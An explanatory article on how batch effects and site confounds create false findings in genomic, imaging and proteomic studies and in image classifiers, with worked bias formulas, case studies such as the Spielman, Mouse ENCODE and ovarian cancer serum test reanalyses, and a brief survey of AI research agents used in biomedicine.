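# Batch effects and site confounds as warnings for AI research assistants

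## What batch effects and site confounds are

Suppose a laboratory wants to know which genes are more active in people with a certain disease. It runs every patient's blood sample on one sequencing machine and every healthy control's on another, and finds that the measured activity of several hundred genes differs between the two groups. Either the disease or the machines may have caused the differences, and no further analysis of the same data can determine which.

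A batch is a group of samples that a laboratory processes together, for example on one day, on one plate or in one sequencing run. A batch effect is a difference in measurements that comes from the batch rather than the biology under study. The same kind of difference between hospitals, laboratories or scanners is called a site effect. Both are common in biomedical data, and often they only add noise. They are much more harmful when they line up with the comparison a study is making, because a difference between machines can then look like an effect of disease in a statistical test or a trained model. Human analysts have made this mistake repeatedly. Software agents built on language models now do some of the same analyses with much less supervision, so it matters whether they make it too.

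*Verification of prognostic expression biomarkers is improved by examining enriched leukemic blasts*, a study of acute myeloid leukemia, sequenced RNA from the same five specimens on two models of Illumina sequencer. Although the biology was identical, 255 genes differed significantly between the machines. All but nine were non-coding (their RNA carries no instructions for a protein), so a search limited to protein-coding genes would have been much less affected. The study also sequenced four specimens, each prepared at three different times, on a single machine, and 39 genes still differed.

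### Where technical variation gets in

Scientists usually want to know the concentration of a molecule, C, but what they measure is an instrument reading, I. The review *Assessing and mitigating batch effects in large-scale omics studies* traces batch effects to the assumption that the two have a fixed relationship, I = f(C). In practice, f changes with reagents, operators and instruments, so the same concentration gives different readings.

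Gene expression data record how much RNA each gene produces, and the measurement can shift at nearly every step. Blood samples may stand for different lengths of time before being spun in a centrifuge. Two common methods of isolating messenger RNA, one that captures the molecules by their tails and one that removes ribosomal RNA, yield different populations of RNA. Laboratories and sequencing machines also differ, as does the software that turns raw reads into a table. In one clinical trial that the review describes, a change in the RNA-extraction solution shifted a gene-based risk score, which led to wrong classifications for 162 patients, 28 of whom received incorrect or unnecessary chemotherapy. In protein measurements, the mass spectrometer's signal also drifts during a run, so the order of the samples can affect the results.

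Genetic association studies compare how often DNA variants occur in people with and without a disease. A person's inherited DNA doesn't depend on the day of the blood draw, but the way it is measured can still create false differences between the groups. Laboratories read variants either with arrays, which are chips that test a preset list of positions, or by sequencing, and software then decides which variant each person carries. *Using previously genotyped controls in genome-wide association studies (GWAS)* warns that differences in sample handling, in platform or in how the software assigns variants can all have this effect. Its own stroke study came close to the two-machine design above. The stroke patients' DNA was tested on one type of array, while the controls came from earlier studies that had mostly used two other types. The project re-genotyped 30 people from the control collections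 to see how much results differed between platforms.

Such disagreement can be large. *GAWMerge expands GWAS sample size and diversity* took 3,235 people who had both array and sequencing data and ran an association study with platform in place of disease. If the data from the two platforms had been equivalent, the study would have found no associations, but it found many. The suspected cause was a computational step that used a different set of variants for each platform, so artifacts can arise during data processing, after measurement is complete. *Inflated expectations* compared 597 cancer-free people with 51,377 people from a public database, using only variants that leave the protein unchanged. There should have been no associations, but the p-values were still too small. The two data sets had gone through the same variant-calling program but different filters afterwards.

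In medical images the variation comes from the scanner and its settings. *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* (Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues, 2019) ranked the sources of this variation in functional MRI brain scans of people at rest. The largest was the direction in which the scanner encodes position, a protocol setting that changes how the image distorts the lower parts of the brain. The manufacturer came next, then the type of receiving coil, then the scanner model.

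The last kind of data is images of cells grown in plastic plates, each with dozens or hundreds of small wells. A laboratory adds a different drug or genetic change to each well, stains the cells and photographs them. Staining, growing time, the microscope and a well's position on the plate can all alter the image, so two plates with the same treatments may look different.

### Twenty-four samples in two batches

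Confounding occurs when a third factor is linked to both the supposed cause and the outcome, so its influence can be mistaken for an effect of that cause. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) uses sunlight as an example. Sun exposure damages skin cells and also raises vitamin D, so vitamin D levels predict skin damage, although in this example taking vitamin D pills would not affect the damaged DNA. In a laboratory study, the batch can be the confounder. It always has some influence on the measurement, and whether it is also linked to the study groups depends on how samples were assigned to batches.

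A hypothetical study measures a gene that the disease does not affect in 12 patients and 12 controls, split into two batches of 12 samples. Every reading in batch A is 2 units too high, and the readings in batch B are correct.

| Batch A (patients / controls) | Batch B (patients / controls) | Average error, patients | Average error, controls | False difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
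| 9 / 3 | 3 / 9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 12 / 0 | 0 / 12 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

If each batch contains six patients and six controls, the error affects both groups equally and cancels out of the comparison, but it still adds noise. If people differ on this gene with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the high batch and the normal one doubles the variance within each group, and an analyst who ignores the batch may miss a real effect. Comparing patients with controls inside each batch, then averaging the two results, removes the extra noise.

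The 9-and-3 design produces a false finding. Three quarters of the patients but only a quarter of the controls are in the high batch, so half of the batch effect appears as a difference between patients and controls. Comparing patients with controls within each batch removes this error too, since both batches contain some of each group. However, the uneven split makes the result less precise, about as precise as that of a balanced study with 18 samples instead of 24.

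If batch A holds 12 patients and no controls, and batch B holds 12 controls and no patients, the two groups can't be compared within either batch. This is complete confounding, in which every batch holds only one study group, so the batch effect can't be separated from the group effect. A measured difference of 2 could come from a batch effect of 2 and no disease effect, a disease effect of 2 and no batch effect, or a disease effect of 5 partly offset by a batch effect of −3. Statisticians call an effect estimable when the study design makes it possible to determine it from the data separately from other effects, and here the disease effect is not estimable. Adding more samples in the same arrangement doesn't help, because even twelve hundred patients in batch A and twelve hundred controls in batch B would only give a very precise estimate of the two effects combined.

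Batch correction, meaning statistical adjustment to remove batch effects, doesn't solve the problem either. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies*, work through a similar case with 12 samples. Subtracting each batch's average works well when the groups are balanced across batches. Under complete confounding, where each batch contains only one group, the same subtraction makes the group averages equal and removes any real difference along with the batch effect.

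There is an exception if the laboratory runs the same reference sample in both batches. Any difference between the reference's two readings then comes from the batch. In the example, the reference would read 2 units higher in batch A, so the batch would account for the whole difference and the disease for none of it. Yu and colleagues recommend expressing every measurement as a ratio to such a reference. The method works only if the batch affects the reference in the same way as the study samples, and the laboratory cannot add the reference after the experiment is over.

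Complete confounding does occur in real studies. *Stratified randomization controls better for batch effects in 450K methylation analysis* describes a study of obesity in Samoan men that put the DNA of 46 obese and 46 lean men on separate chips. The investigators then ran a second study of the same size with the groups balanced across chips, and they could remove the chip effects effectively only in that second study. Partial confounding is more common. Yu and colleagues consider a balanced design almost impossible to achieve in practice, and say the problem usually arises in studies that run for years or span several centers. In a study that follows people over time, for instance, samples collected later are often also processed later.

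### A different scanner or different patients

The batch effects described so far are pure error. Differences between hospitals are harder to deal with because hospitals differ in whom they treat as well as in their machines. A hospital with older patients will have different brain scans even if its scanner is perfect, because older brains really are different.

Yamashita and colleagues found a way to tell the two apart. They sent nine healthy men to 12 sites and scanned them at each one, 411 sessions in all. Since the men stayed the same, any consistent difference between sites had to come from the equipment and its settings. The researchers combined these scans with existing ones of patients and controls from six of the sites, all taken under one common protocol, and estimated everything together, across 35,778 connections between brain regions. They measured the size of each influence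 by how widely its effects spread over the connections:

| Source of variation | Standard deviation of its effects |
|---|---|
| Differences between individual people | 0.066 |
| Scanner and settings | 0.041 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.038 |
| Depression | 0.033 |
| Autism | 0.030 |
| Differences in who each site recruited | 0.021 to 0.027 |

The scanner had a larger effect than any of the three disorders, and recruitment had nearly as large an effect as the disorders did. All 49 patients with autism came from one site, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of autism from the peculiarities of that site's patients, and the autism figure includes both.

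Differences between scanners and differences between patients need different remedies. Scanner differences are errors, so removing them improves the data, but removing patient differences discards real biological information. Common correction methods remove both, because they estimate the total difference between sites and subtract all of it. It is better to account for real patient differences, for example by age or disease subtype, and to recruit more widely. Yamashita and colleagues found that a model in which each site drew on its own subpopulation fitted their data best. If that is right, recruiting more patients from the same few hospitals would never produce a representative sample. The study had only six sites, so the result is suggestive at most.

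Castro and colleagues sort the remedies for predictive models along similar lines. The remedy for new scanners or protocols is to harmonize the images. If the only difference is that a disease is more common at the new hospital, the modeler can reweight the training data to match, provided someone knows how common it is there. A different mix of patients may need no correction when the label comes from the image itself, as in outlining an organ, and the training data include patients like the new ones. Methods that force the images from two hospitals to look alike may make predictions worse when the hospitals differ in how common the disease is.

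Both kinds of difference can mislead a model that learns from data. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no lasting connection to what the label stands for. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model trained on images from a high-resolution research scanner, mostly of younger men. A hospital then wants to use the model on older men scanned with ordinary scanners. Because image quality is associated with age, and age with cancer, the model may learn that image quality predicts cancer. Confounding is a property of the data that a model can learn to use as a shortcut. An ordinary test may not reveal the problem, because test images from the same hospitals contain the same shortcut. Image classifiers have learned to exploit differences between hospitals and scanners in this way.

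### AI research agents

An AI research agent is a system built on a language model that plans analyses, writes and runs code, and reports conclusions. Four names come up often in biomedicine:

- Biomni, from Stanford University, is a general assistant with a large stock of biomedical databases and software. A prototype is in use in more than 10,000 labs, according to Stanford's *Meet Biomni* (2026).
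- Robin, from the research organization FutureHouse, links hypothesis, experimental strategy and data analysis in one workflow, as Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, describe. It proposed a drug candidate for a common eye disease.
- Co-Scientist, from Google DeepMind, has several agents argue over hypotheses in a tournament. Of five drugs tested on its suggestion against a form of leukemia, three showed activity in the laboratory, according to AACR's *Eye on AI*, an article from the American Association for Cancer Research.
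- Kosmos has produced seven discoveries in fields from metabolomics to materials science, three of which matched findings that other scientists had not yet formally published, as Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026), in *BixBench3*, report.

People stay involved to varying degrees. Nature Asia reported that the teams behind Robin and Co-Scientist say a scientist would always be involved, and a Biomni user can inspect the plan and step in at any point. But users' requests can be very open-ended. Technology Networks' *AI Co-Scientist Created To Accelerate Biomedical Research* describes a user who gave Biomni more than 450 files of glucose, food and activity data and asked it to find "interesting and plausible hypotheses". Biomni cleaned and merged the files and returned patterns in 40 minutes. Its senior author thinks this work would take a person 60 hours or more. Other agents, such as those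 in *Omics data discovery agents*, fetch and reanalyze published data sets.

Koch and colleagues tested how well agents handle a whole study by giving 13 language models the raw data from 20 published biology papers and instructions on which methods to use. In August 2026, the best model reproduced 48% of the requested results closely enough to keep their scientific meaning. The test measures agreement with the published papers, so, as its designers acknowledge, it inherits any errors in them. If one of those papers had mistaken a batch effect for biology, an agent that repeated the mistake would have received full marks.

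## How a confounded laboratory design produces false biological findings

In the example with 24 samples, the batch effect produced a false difference between patients and controls because the laboratory had divided them unevenly between two batches. The same reasoning gives a formula for the size of the error in any study with two batches.

### The bias formula

Suppose a gene's true difference between cases and controls is b, and one of the two batches reads g units too high. Let p₁ be the share of the cases that are in the high batch, and p₀ the share of the controls. If a perfect instrument would find an average of m in the controls, the averages that the laboratory actually measures are:

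- cases: m + b + g × p₁
- controls: m + g × p₀

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured difference = b + g(p₁ − p₀)

The bias, g(p₁ − p₀), is the size of the batch effect multiplied by the imbalance of the design. A laboratory seldom knows g beforehand and can't reduce it to zero, but it chooses p₁ and p₀.

The earlier design with nine patients and three controls in the high batch has p₁ = 0.75 and p₀ = 0.25. For a gene that the disease doesn't affect (b = 0), a batch effect of 1 produces a false difference of 0.5. The same bias can hide a real effect. If the disease lowers the gene's activity by 0.5, the measured difference is zero.

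Under complete confounding, p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 0, so the measured difference is b + g, and b cannot be estimated separately.

Each gene has its own g. A batch may raise the measurements for some genes, lower them for others and leave the rest unchanged. A confounded study of 10,000 genes therefore tends to produce a long list of false differences, which looks much like the list a real disease would produce.

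### What it costs to adjust for batch

Analysts usually deal with a known batch by fitting a regression, a model that estimates the effects of group and batch together. In effect, it makes the same within-batch comparison as in the earlier example, which removes the bias as long as the batch shifts cases and controls by the same amount. The price is precision. Compared with a balanced study of the same size, the variance of the estimated group difference grows by a factor of

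1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between group and batch. When the two groups are equal in size and the two batches are too, r is simply p₁ − p₀, the same imbalance that appears in the bias.

The factor has this form because the regression can use only the part of the group label that the batch doesn't predict. The batch predicts a share r² of the variation in the label, which leaves 1 − r². The table applies this to 20 cases and 20 controls, with a batch effect of 1 and no true difference.

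| Cases / controls in the high batch | r | False difference without adjustment | Variance after adjustment, relative to a balanced study | Balanced study of equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 samples |
| 15 / 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 30 samples |
| 18 / 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 14 samples |
| 19 / 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 8 samples |
| 20 / 0 | 1 | 1 | no limit | none |

With 19 cases and one control in the high batch, any comparison within a batch depends on that one control or on the one case in the other batch. If those two people swap batches, r becomes 1, the denominator becomes zero, and no comparison within a batch is possible.

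An analyst may not notice complete confounding. Severe partial confounding at least produces wide confidence intervals, which are a warning. When confounding is complete, the standard regression function in R, a common statistical language, keeps whichever of the two variables the analyst listed first and leaves the other's estimate blank, with a brief note about "singularities". If group came first, the output contains an ordinary-looking estimate of the disease effect, often with a narrow confidence interval, but that estimate is actually b + g.

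### Larger samples and stricter thresholds

A common response to a doubtful finding is to collect more data. Here that makes matters worse. A test statistic is the measured difference divided by its standard error, and with n people in each group the standard error is the within-group standard deviation times √(2/n). For a false difference of half a standard deviation, the statistic is therefore

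0.5 × √(n/2)

With 20 samples per group this is about 1.6, which corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.12, and most researchers would dismiss it. With 200 per group it is 5, and the p-value is below one in a million. The bias is the same size in both studies, but there is less noise around it in the larger one, so researchers running that study report a discovery.

Correction for multiple testing doesn't help much either. Testing 20,000 genes at the usual threshold of 0.05 should produce about 1,000 false positives by chance. The Bonferroni method divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0000025. Even so, the false finding in the study with 200 per group still passes. These methods protect against chance differences, but a batch effect is a real difference between the two sets of measurements. The test detects it correctly, and the mistake is attributing it to the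 disease.

### Two populations measured in different years

A 2007 study by Spielman and colleagues compared gene activity between people of European ancestry and people of Chinese or Japanese ancestry. They used cell lines, which are cells grown continuously in the laboratory, and microarrays, which are chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. About 26% of the 4,197 genes differed between the groups at a p-value below 0.00001, a strict threshold that allowed for the number of tests.

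Akey, Biswas and colleagues (2007), in *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations*, reanalyzed Spielman's data. They used the distribution of all the p-values to estimate how many genes differed. If no gene differs, the p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a surplus of small ones shows roughly how many genes differ. Their estimate was at least 78%, which they thought implausible. They had recently estimated 17% in a similar comparison between people of European and Yoruban ancestry.

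They first looked for a fault in the statistics. Permutation tests, bootstrap tests and rank tests all gave nearly the same figure. Spielman's study was also larger than theirs, so they drew 1,000 random subsets of eight people from each population to match the size of their own study. The average figure was still 43%.

The explanation was in the raw data, which Spielman's team had deposited in a public archive. The first lines of each microarray file hold the date of its creation. The laboratory had processed most of the European arrays in 2003 and 2004, and all of the Asian ones in 2005 and 2006. Akey and colleagues then ran the same estimate on different comparisons:

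| Comparison | Genes estimated to differ |
|---|---|
| European and Asian ancestry | 78% |
| Year of processing | 94% |
| European and Asian ancestry, adjusted for year | 0% |
| Year of processing, European ancestry only | 79% |

The last row is the strongest evidence of a batch effect. Everyone in it has European ancestry, yet as many genes differ between processing years as between the two populations. The 0% is much less informative, because population and year overlapped so closely that adjusting for one removed the other. Akey and colleagues claimed only that nobody could attribute the differences to biology from these data, not that all the differences were artifacts.

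Spielman and Cheung replied in the same issue and agreed that batch and population were confounded. Their original paper had said the cells were grown and processed with randomization by population, but they acknowledged that "this was not actually done". They explained that they had grown some other European cell lines alongside the Asian ones, but those lines weren't part of the comparison. Only four of the Europeans in the study had arrays from the later years, so any comparison adjusted for year would depend on those four people.

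They still defended their results, arguing that Akey and colleagues had examined only one part of the paper, that another group's published study had confirmed the findings, and that the genetic evidence also supported them. For the genes with the strongest evidence of a nearby variant that controls their activity, differences in the variant's frequency largely explained the differences in activity between populations.

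The genetic argument has some force. If carriers of a variant show higher gene activity than other people of the same ancestry, the gap between the early and late arrays is unlikely to be the cause. If that variant is also more common in one population, it would create a real difference between the populations. But this argument applies only to the genes with the best genetic evidence, so it supports a much smaller claim than a difference in a quarter of all genes tested. Akey and colleagues had also warned that a variant whose frequency differs between batches can show a false association with gene activity. This risk is greatest if an analysis pools the two populations.

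Later studies used sequencing. *Transcriptome variation in human populations and its potential application in forensics*, a 2019 review, describes one that compared 20 cell lines from people of European and Chinese ancestry and found just over 400 genes that differed, mostly modestly. *Transcriptome Sequencing from Diverse Human Populations Reveals Differentiated Regulatory Architecture* covered 45 people from seven populations around the world. Population accounted for about 25% of the variation in gene activity between individuals, but few genes differed systematically. Both studies are small enough to have missed many modest differences, so they don't establish the true proportion, but neither supports a figure near 78%.

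### Mouse and human tissues

The Mouse ENCODE Consortium collected genomic data to learn how well the mouse can stand in for humans in biomedical research. In 2014 its members reported, in papers including one by Lin and colleagues, that gene activity seemed to depend more on species than on tissue. Madhusoodanan's *Batch Effect Behind Species-Specific Results?* gives the example that gene activity in the mouse heart looked more like that in the mouse brain or liver than that in the human heart. Earlier studies had mostly found the opposite, and if the new result were right, it would cast doubt on the mouse as a model for human disease.

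Lin and colleagues knew that existing human and mouse data were confounded because they came from different laboratories at different times, and they clearly stated this limitation. To avoid it, they collected new data on 13 tissues from each species in one laboratory with one protocol, but confounding was introduced again at the sequencing stage.

Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, reconstructed how the laboratory had sequenced the samples in the study by Lin and colleagues. Lin's team told them, on request, which sequence files the study had used. Each DNA fragment a sequencing machine reads gets an identifier that includes the machine, the run, the flow cell (the glass slide that holds the DNA) and the lane on that slide. From these identifiers, they found that the laboratory had sequenced the 26 samples in five batches, only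 one of which contained both species. The other four formed two pairs. Each pair had one human batch and one mouse batch, with almost identical tissues in both.

This would have been easy to avoid by tagging each sample with a short DNA barcode, mixing all 26 into one pool and running the pool on several lanes, so that every lane contained every sample.

The identifiers are in the raw sequence files but are lost when software turns the reads into a table of gene activity. Analysts often start from this table. A person or an AI agent who has only the table cannot count the samples of each species in each batch unless someone has recorded the batches separately. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) have since tested whether agents change course when an intermediate check fails.

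Gilad and Mizrahi-Man first reproduced the original result, in which the samples grouped mostly by species, using 14,744 genes that have a single counterpart in the other species. When they repeated the analysis with ComBat, a batch correction program, the samples grouped by tissue. Principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation among samples, gives a measure of the change. After correction, none of the five largest patterns, which together covered 56% of the variation, separated the species, but the sixth, which covered 6%, did.

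The reanalysis differed from the original in several other ways, including which genes it left out and how it counted reads. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man found that only the batch correction made a large difference. They also acknowledged that they found grouping by tissue more intuitive and would have been readier to accept methods that produced it.

The corrected result can't be assumed to be true. Batch and species coincided almost completely, so ComBat removed most of the species difference along with the batch effect, as Gilad and Mizrahi-Man point out. They considered a more elaborate model that would make use of having five batches but only two species. However, the two human-only batches shared a run and a flow cell, while the two mouse-only batches came from different machines, so the differences between batches were probably not comparable. They called the consortium's conclusions "unwarranted,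 not wrong".

The criticism first appeared as a series of posts on Twitter. The Molecular Ecologist's *Another lesson in genomics experimental design and avoiding batch effects* (2015) reported many calls for Lin and colleagues to retract their paper but took no side. According to Vence's *Week in Review*, Michael Snyder, one of the paper's authors, was not convinced that the reanalysis affected the results and thought social media was the wrong place for such a critique.

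*Gene-specific patterns of expression variation across organs and species* (2016) offered a more substantial defense. Its first author, Breschi, had also worked on the original study. The paper accepts that the design makes batch and species impossible to separate, but argues that the batch effect was probably not the dominant factor, because the original data group by organ when the analysis is limited to five organs that an earlier study had also used. If a large batch effect had driven the result, it should have split these five organs by species too.

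This limits how large the batch effect could be, because in those five organs species and batch combined matter less than the differences between organs. But the original claim concerned all 13 tissues, some of which resemble each other more closely, and there the combined effect outweighed the differences between tissues. The five-organ test can't show how much of that combined effect came from species and how much from sequencing.

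Other data are more useful for the biological question. *Meta-analysis of RNA-seq expression data across species, tissues and studies* matched each sample only with samples from other studies, so a shared batch could not make two samples look alike. Samples from different species matched by tissue at least 90% of the time in most combinations of studies, and 70 to 80% of the time in combinations that included one of Lin's two data sets. When the meta-analysis pooled 95 samples from 11 species, all of them grouped by tissue.

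That pooled analysis used only five tissues, however, and Lin and colleagues had argued from the start that earlier studies found grouping by tissue because they relied on a few highly specialized tissues. *Multi‐Layer Transcriptomic Comparison Across Human, Pig, and Mouse* (2026) compared more than 16,000 samples from 15 tissues and found that they also group mainly by tissue. The original conclusion now looks wrong as a general rule, but the reanalysis alone could show only that the evidence for it was inadequate.

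### A blood test for ovarian cancer

The damage from the two studies of gene activity was largely confined to the scientific literature. A 2002 study by Petricoin and colleagues came much closer to affecting patients. It used a mass spectrometer to measure proteins in blood serum and reported patterns that could distinguish ovarian cancer from benign ovarian conditions. These results, and a later study that seemed to confirm them, led to a diagnostic test.

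Baggerly and colleagues showed in 2004 that disease status was confounded with the date the samples were run. The run dates revealed the confound, much as the file dates had in Spielman's data. By then the test was already on its way to market. Critics objected after advertising for it had begun, and the US Food and Drug Administration blocked its use pending further validation.

A later analysis of the 2002 data found that the processing group predicted disease status perfectly, so the two were completely confounded. Of the 15,154 measurements per sample, 51.7% differed significantly between processing groups, and the same percentage differed between disease groups, because both tests compared the same groups of samples under different labels. A model trained on these data to predict disease could have relied on differences in processing instead of biology.

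### How common the problem is

That later analysis was part of a 2010 survey by a team based mainly at Johns Hopkins University. The team found batch effects in all nine data sets it examined, which came from several technologies. It calculated how many measurements in each set were associated with the processing date or group. For the six sets that compared groups of people or samples, it also calculated how far that date or group overlapped with the comparison, from 0% (no confounding) to 100% (complete confounding).

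| Data set | Measurements associated with date or processing group | Overlap with the study's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer, blood proteins | 51.7% | 100% |
| European and Asian ancestry, gene activity | 73.7% | 77.6% |
| Bladder cancer, gene activity | 50.5% | 29.7% |
| Several populations, DNA copy number | 99.5% | 29.2% |
| Bipolar disorder, DNA copy number | 83.8% | 12.2% |
| 1000 Genomes Project, DNA sequencing | 32.1% | 24.2% |

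In the other three data sets, all from a large ovarian cancer project, between 62.8% and 83.8% of the measurements were associated with the date or group.

The two columns correspond to the two parts of the bias formula, with the first showing how widespread the shifts g are and the second reflecting the imbalance p₁ − p₀. A high value in one column doesn't imply a high value in the other. The bipolar study had many affected measurements but a fairly well-balanced design. If it had used only two equal batches, an overlap of 12.2% would correspond to a correlation r of about 0.35. Roughly a third of each shift would then appear as bias in an unadjusted comparison, which is still enough to cause false findings in a large study, but adjusting for batch would increase the variance by only 14%.

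The survey establishes that batch effects are normal in such data, and that an analyst should expect them even where nobody has complained. The nine data sets weren't a random sample, though. The team chose three of them because critics had already found problems there. An association with the processing date doesn't mean that a study's conclusions are wrong, either.

Normalization, the first step in most analyses, adjusts each sample so that its overall distribution of values matches the others, but it doesn't remove batch effects. In the bladder cancer data, the normalized samples looked alike overall, yet hundreds of individual genes still differed by processing date, and the healthy samples grouped perfectly by that date. Batch effects can also change the correlations between genes. In Spielman's data, some pairs of genes that rose and fell together in one year's arrays moved in opposite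 directions in another year's, which could mislead anyone using these correlations to work out which genes act together.

The processing date is also an incomplete record of what went wrong. It stands in for conditions that laboratories often don't record, such as room temperature, reagent quality or ozone levels. In the sequencing data from the 1000 Genomes Project, 32% of the measurements were associated with the date, but up to 73% were associated with one of the largest patterns in the data. Biology was unlikely to explain that pattern, because only 17% of the measurements were associated with the biological groups. Adjusting for date alone would probably have left much of the technical variation in place.

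Of 219 microarray studies published in the first half of 2010 with more than 30 samples, fewer than ten percent addressed batch effects.

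## How image models learn the hospital, the scanner or the plate

In the studies of gene activity, a batch effect distorted a comparison that an analyst had chosen. With an image classifier, nobody chooses the features. Developers supply images with labels such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and a training program repeatedly has the model predict the labels, measures the error and adjusts the model slightly to reduce it. The model can therefore learn any feature that helps predict the label, such as a shadow on the lung or, if one hospital has more pneumonia patients than the others, the style of lettering on that hospital's X-rays.

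### Two hospitals with different disease rates

Suppose a data set contains 100 patients from each of two hospitals, with 40 ill at hospital A and 5 at hospital B. A model that can't tell the images apart does best by predicting the overall rate of illness, 22.5%, for every patient. A model that recognizes the hospital can predict a 40% chance of illness for everyone at A and a 5% chance for everyone at B. This lowers the log loss, a common measure of error in training, from 0.53 to 0.44, although the model has learned nothing about what the disease looks like.

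Researchers usually summarize such a model's performance by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random case above a random control. Chance is 0.5, a perfect score is 1, and a tie counts as half. The 45 ill and 155 healthy patients form 6,975 pairs:

| Ill patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 3,800 | Ill patient |
| A | A | 2,400 | Tie |
| B | B | 475 | Tie |
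| B | A | 300 | Healthy patient |

The AUC is (3,800 + 2,875/2) / 6,975, or about 0.75. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5 and the model is useless to the doctors there.

For any two hospitals, a model that recognizes only the hospital has

AUC = 0.5 + (p₁ − p₀)/2

where p₁ is the share of the ill patients who come from the hospital with more disease (here 40 of 45) and p₀ is the share of the healthy patients who do (60 of 155). The difference p₁ − p₀ is the same imbalance that determined the bias in a study with two batches.

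Real models usually combine clues about the hospital with signs of disease. Suppose a faint shadow is three times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. Starting from hospital A's disease rate, the shadow raises the chance of illness to 67%, but starting from B's rate, it raises the chance to only 14%. This inference is sound as long as the patients come from those two hospitals, and doctors also consider how common a disease is where they work. But the overall AUC exaggerates how well the model separates ill from healthy people at any one hospital. At a third hospital, the model may apply A's rate or B's, depending on which hospital's images the new ones resemble.

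### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network run by Indiana University. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained the same kind of neural network on images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both, then tested each version on images not used in its training. The table gives the AUCs.

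| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Training on both sources barely changed the results within either one, but the model's AUC on the pooled test set rose to 0.931, far above its AUC at the NIH or Mount Sinai separately. The extra performance has to come from pairs with one patient from each source, where knowing the hospital helps a great deal. After outside review, the researchers added a model that used no images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate. Its AUC on the pooled set was 0.861, about what the formula above gives for these disease rates.

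A separate network, trained to identify the source of each image, made only 14 mistakes on the 30,450 test images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. Cropping out the marker would not have hidden the source, because most of the image also revealed it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

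Using images from a single hospital doesn't necessarily help either. Another network correctly identified the department for 5,805 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and 449 from its emergency department, with no errors. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers discovered only later, when they looked through the images by eye, that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colors.

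These networks were asked to identify the source, so their success shows only that the information was available. To test whether a pneumonia model would use it, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from the NIH and half from Mount Sinai. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but the split of cases between the two sources varied. The fourth column below, calculated from the formula, gives the AUC a model would get by recognizing the hospital alone.

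| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC, pooled test set | AUC from the hospital alone | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.76 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.71 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.50 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.71 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.76 | 0.641 |

The model appeared to perform better on the pooled test set as the gap in disease rates widened, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. None of this improvement carried over to Indiana. Results there seemed to get worse, but the decline is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images. The difference between the pooled and Indiana results is much more certain, since it was statistically significant in all four unbalanced groups and absent in the balanced one.

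Part of the original gap in disease rates came from the labels. The software that read Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other sources used. The source of the gap makes no difference in training, because the model lowers its error by predicting the label, whatever the label means at each hospital.

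### COVID-19 and the source of the images

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that their models could detect the disease in chest X-rays. The teams had typically taken images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another, so disease status was completely confounded with image source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models the same way, using 408 positive images from a public collection of journal figures and web pages and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The models did well on new images from these sources but lost about half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

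The researchers then trained models on the Spanish images. This data set seemed fairer because its positive and negative images came from the same region and the same research team had published them. But the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods. These models also did well on images like those they were trained on and poorly on the other data set.

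A model's performance can drop at a new hospital for reasons other than having learned to recognize the old one, and DeGrave and colleagues checked some of them. Simpler models lost as much performance as complex ones. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some images labeled positive may have shown normal-looking lungs, in which no model could have detected the infection. But the drop persisted when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

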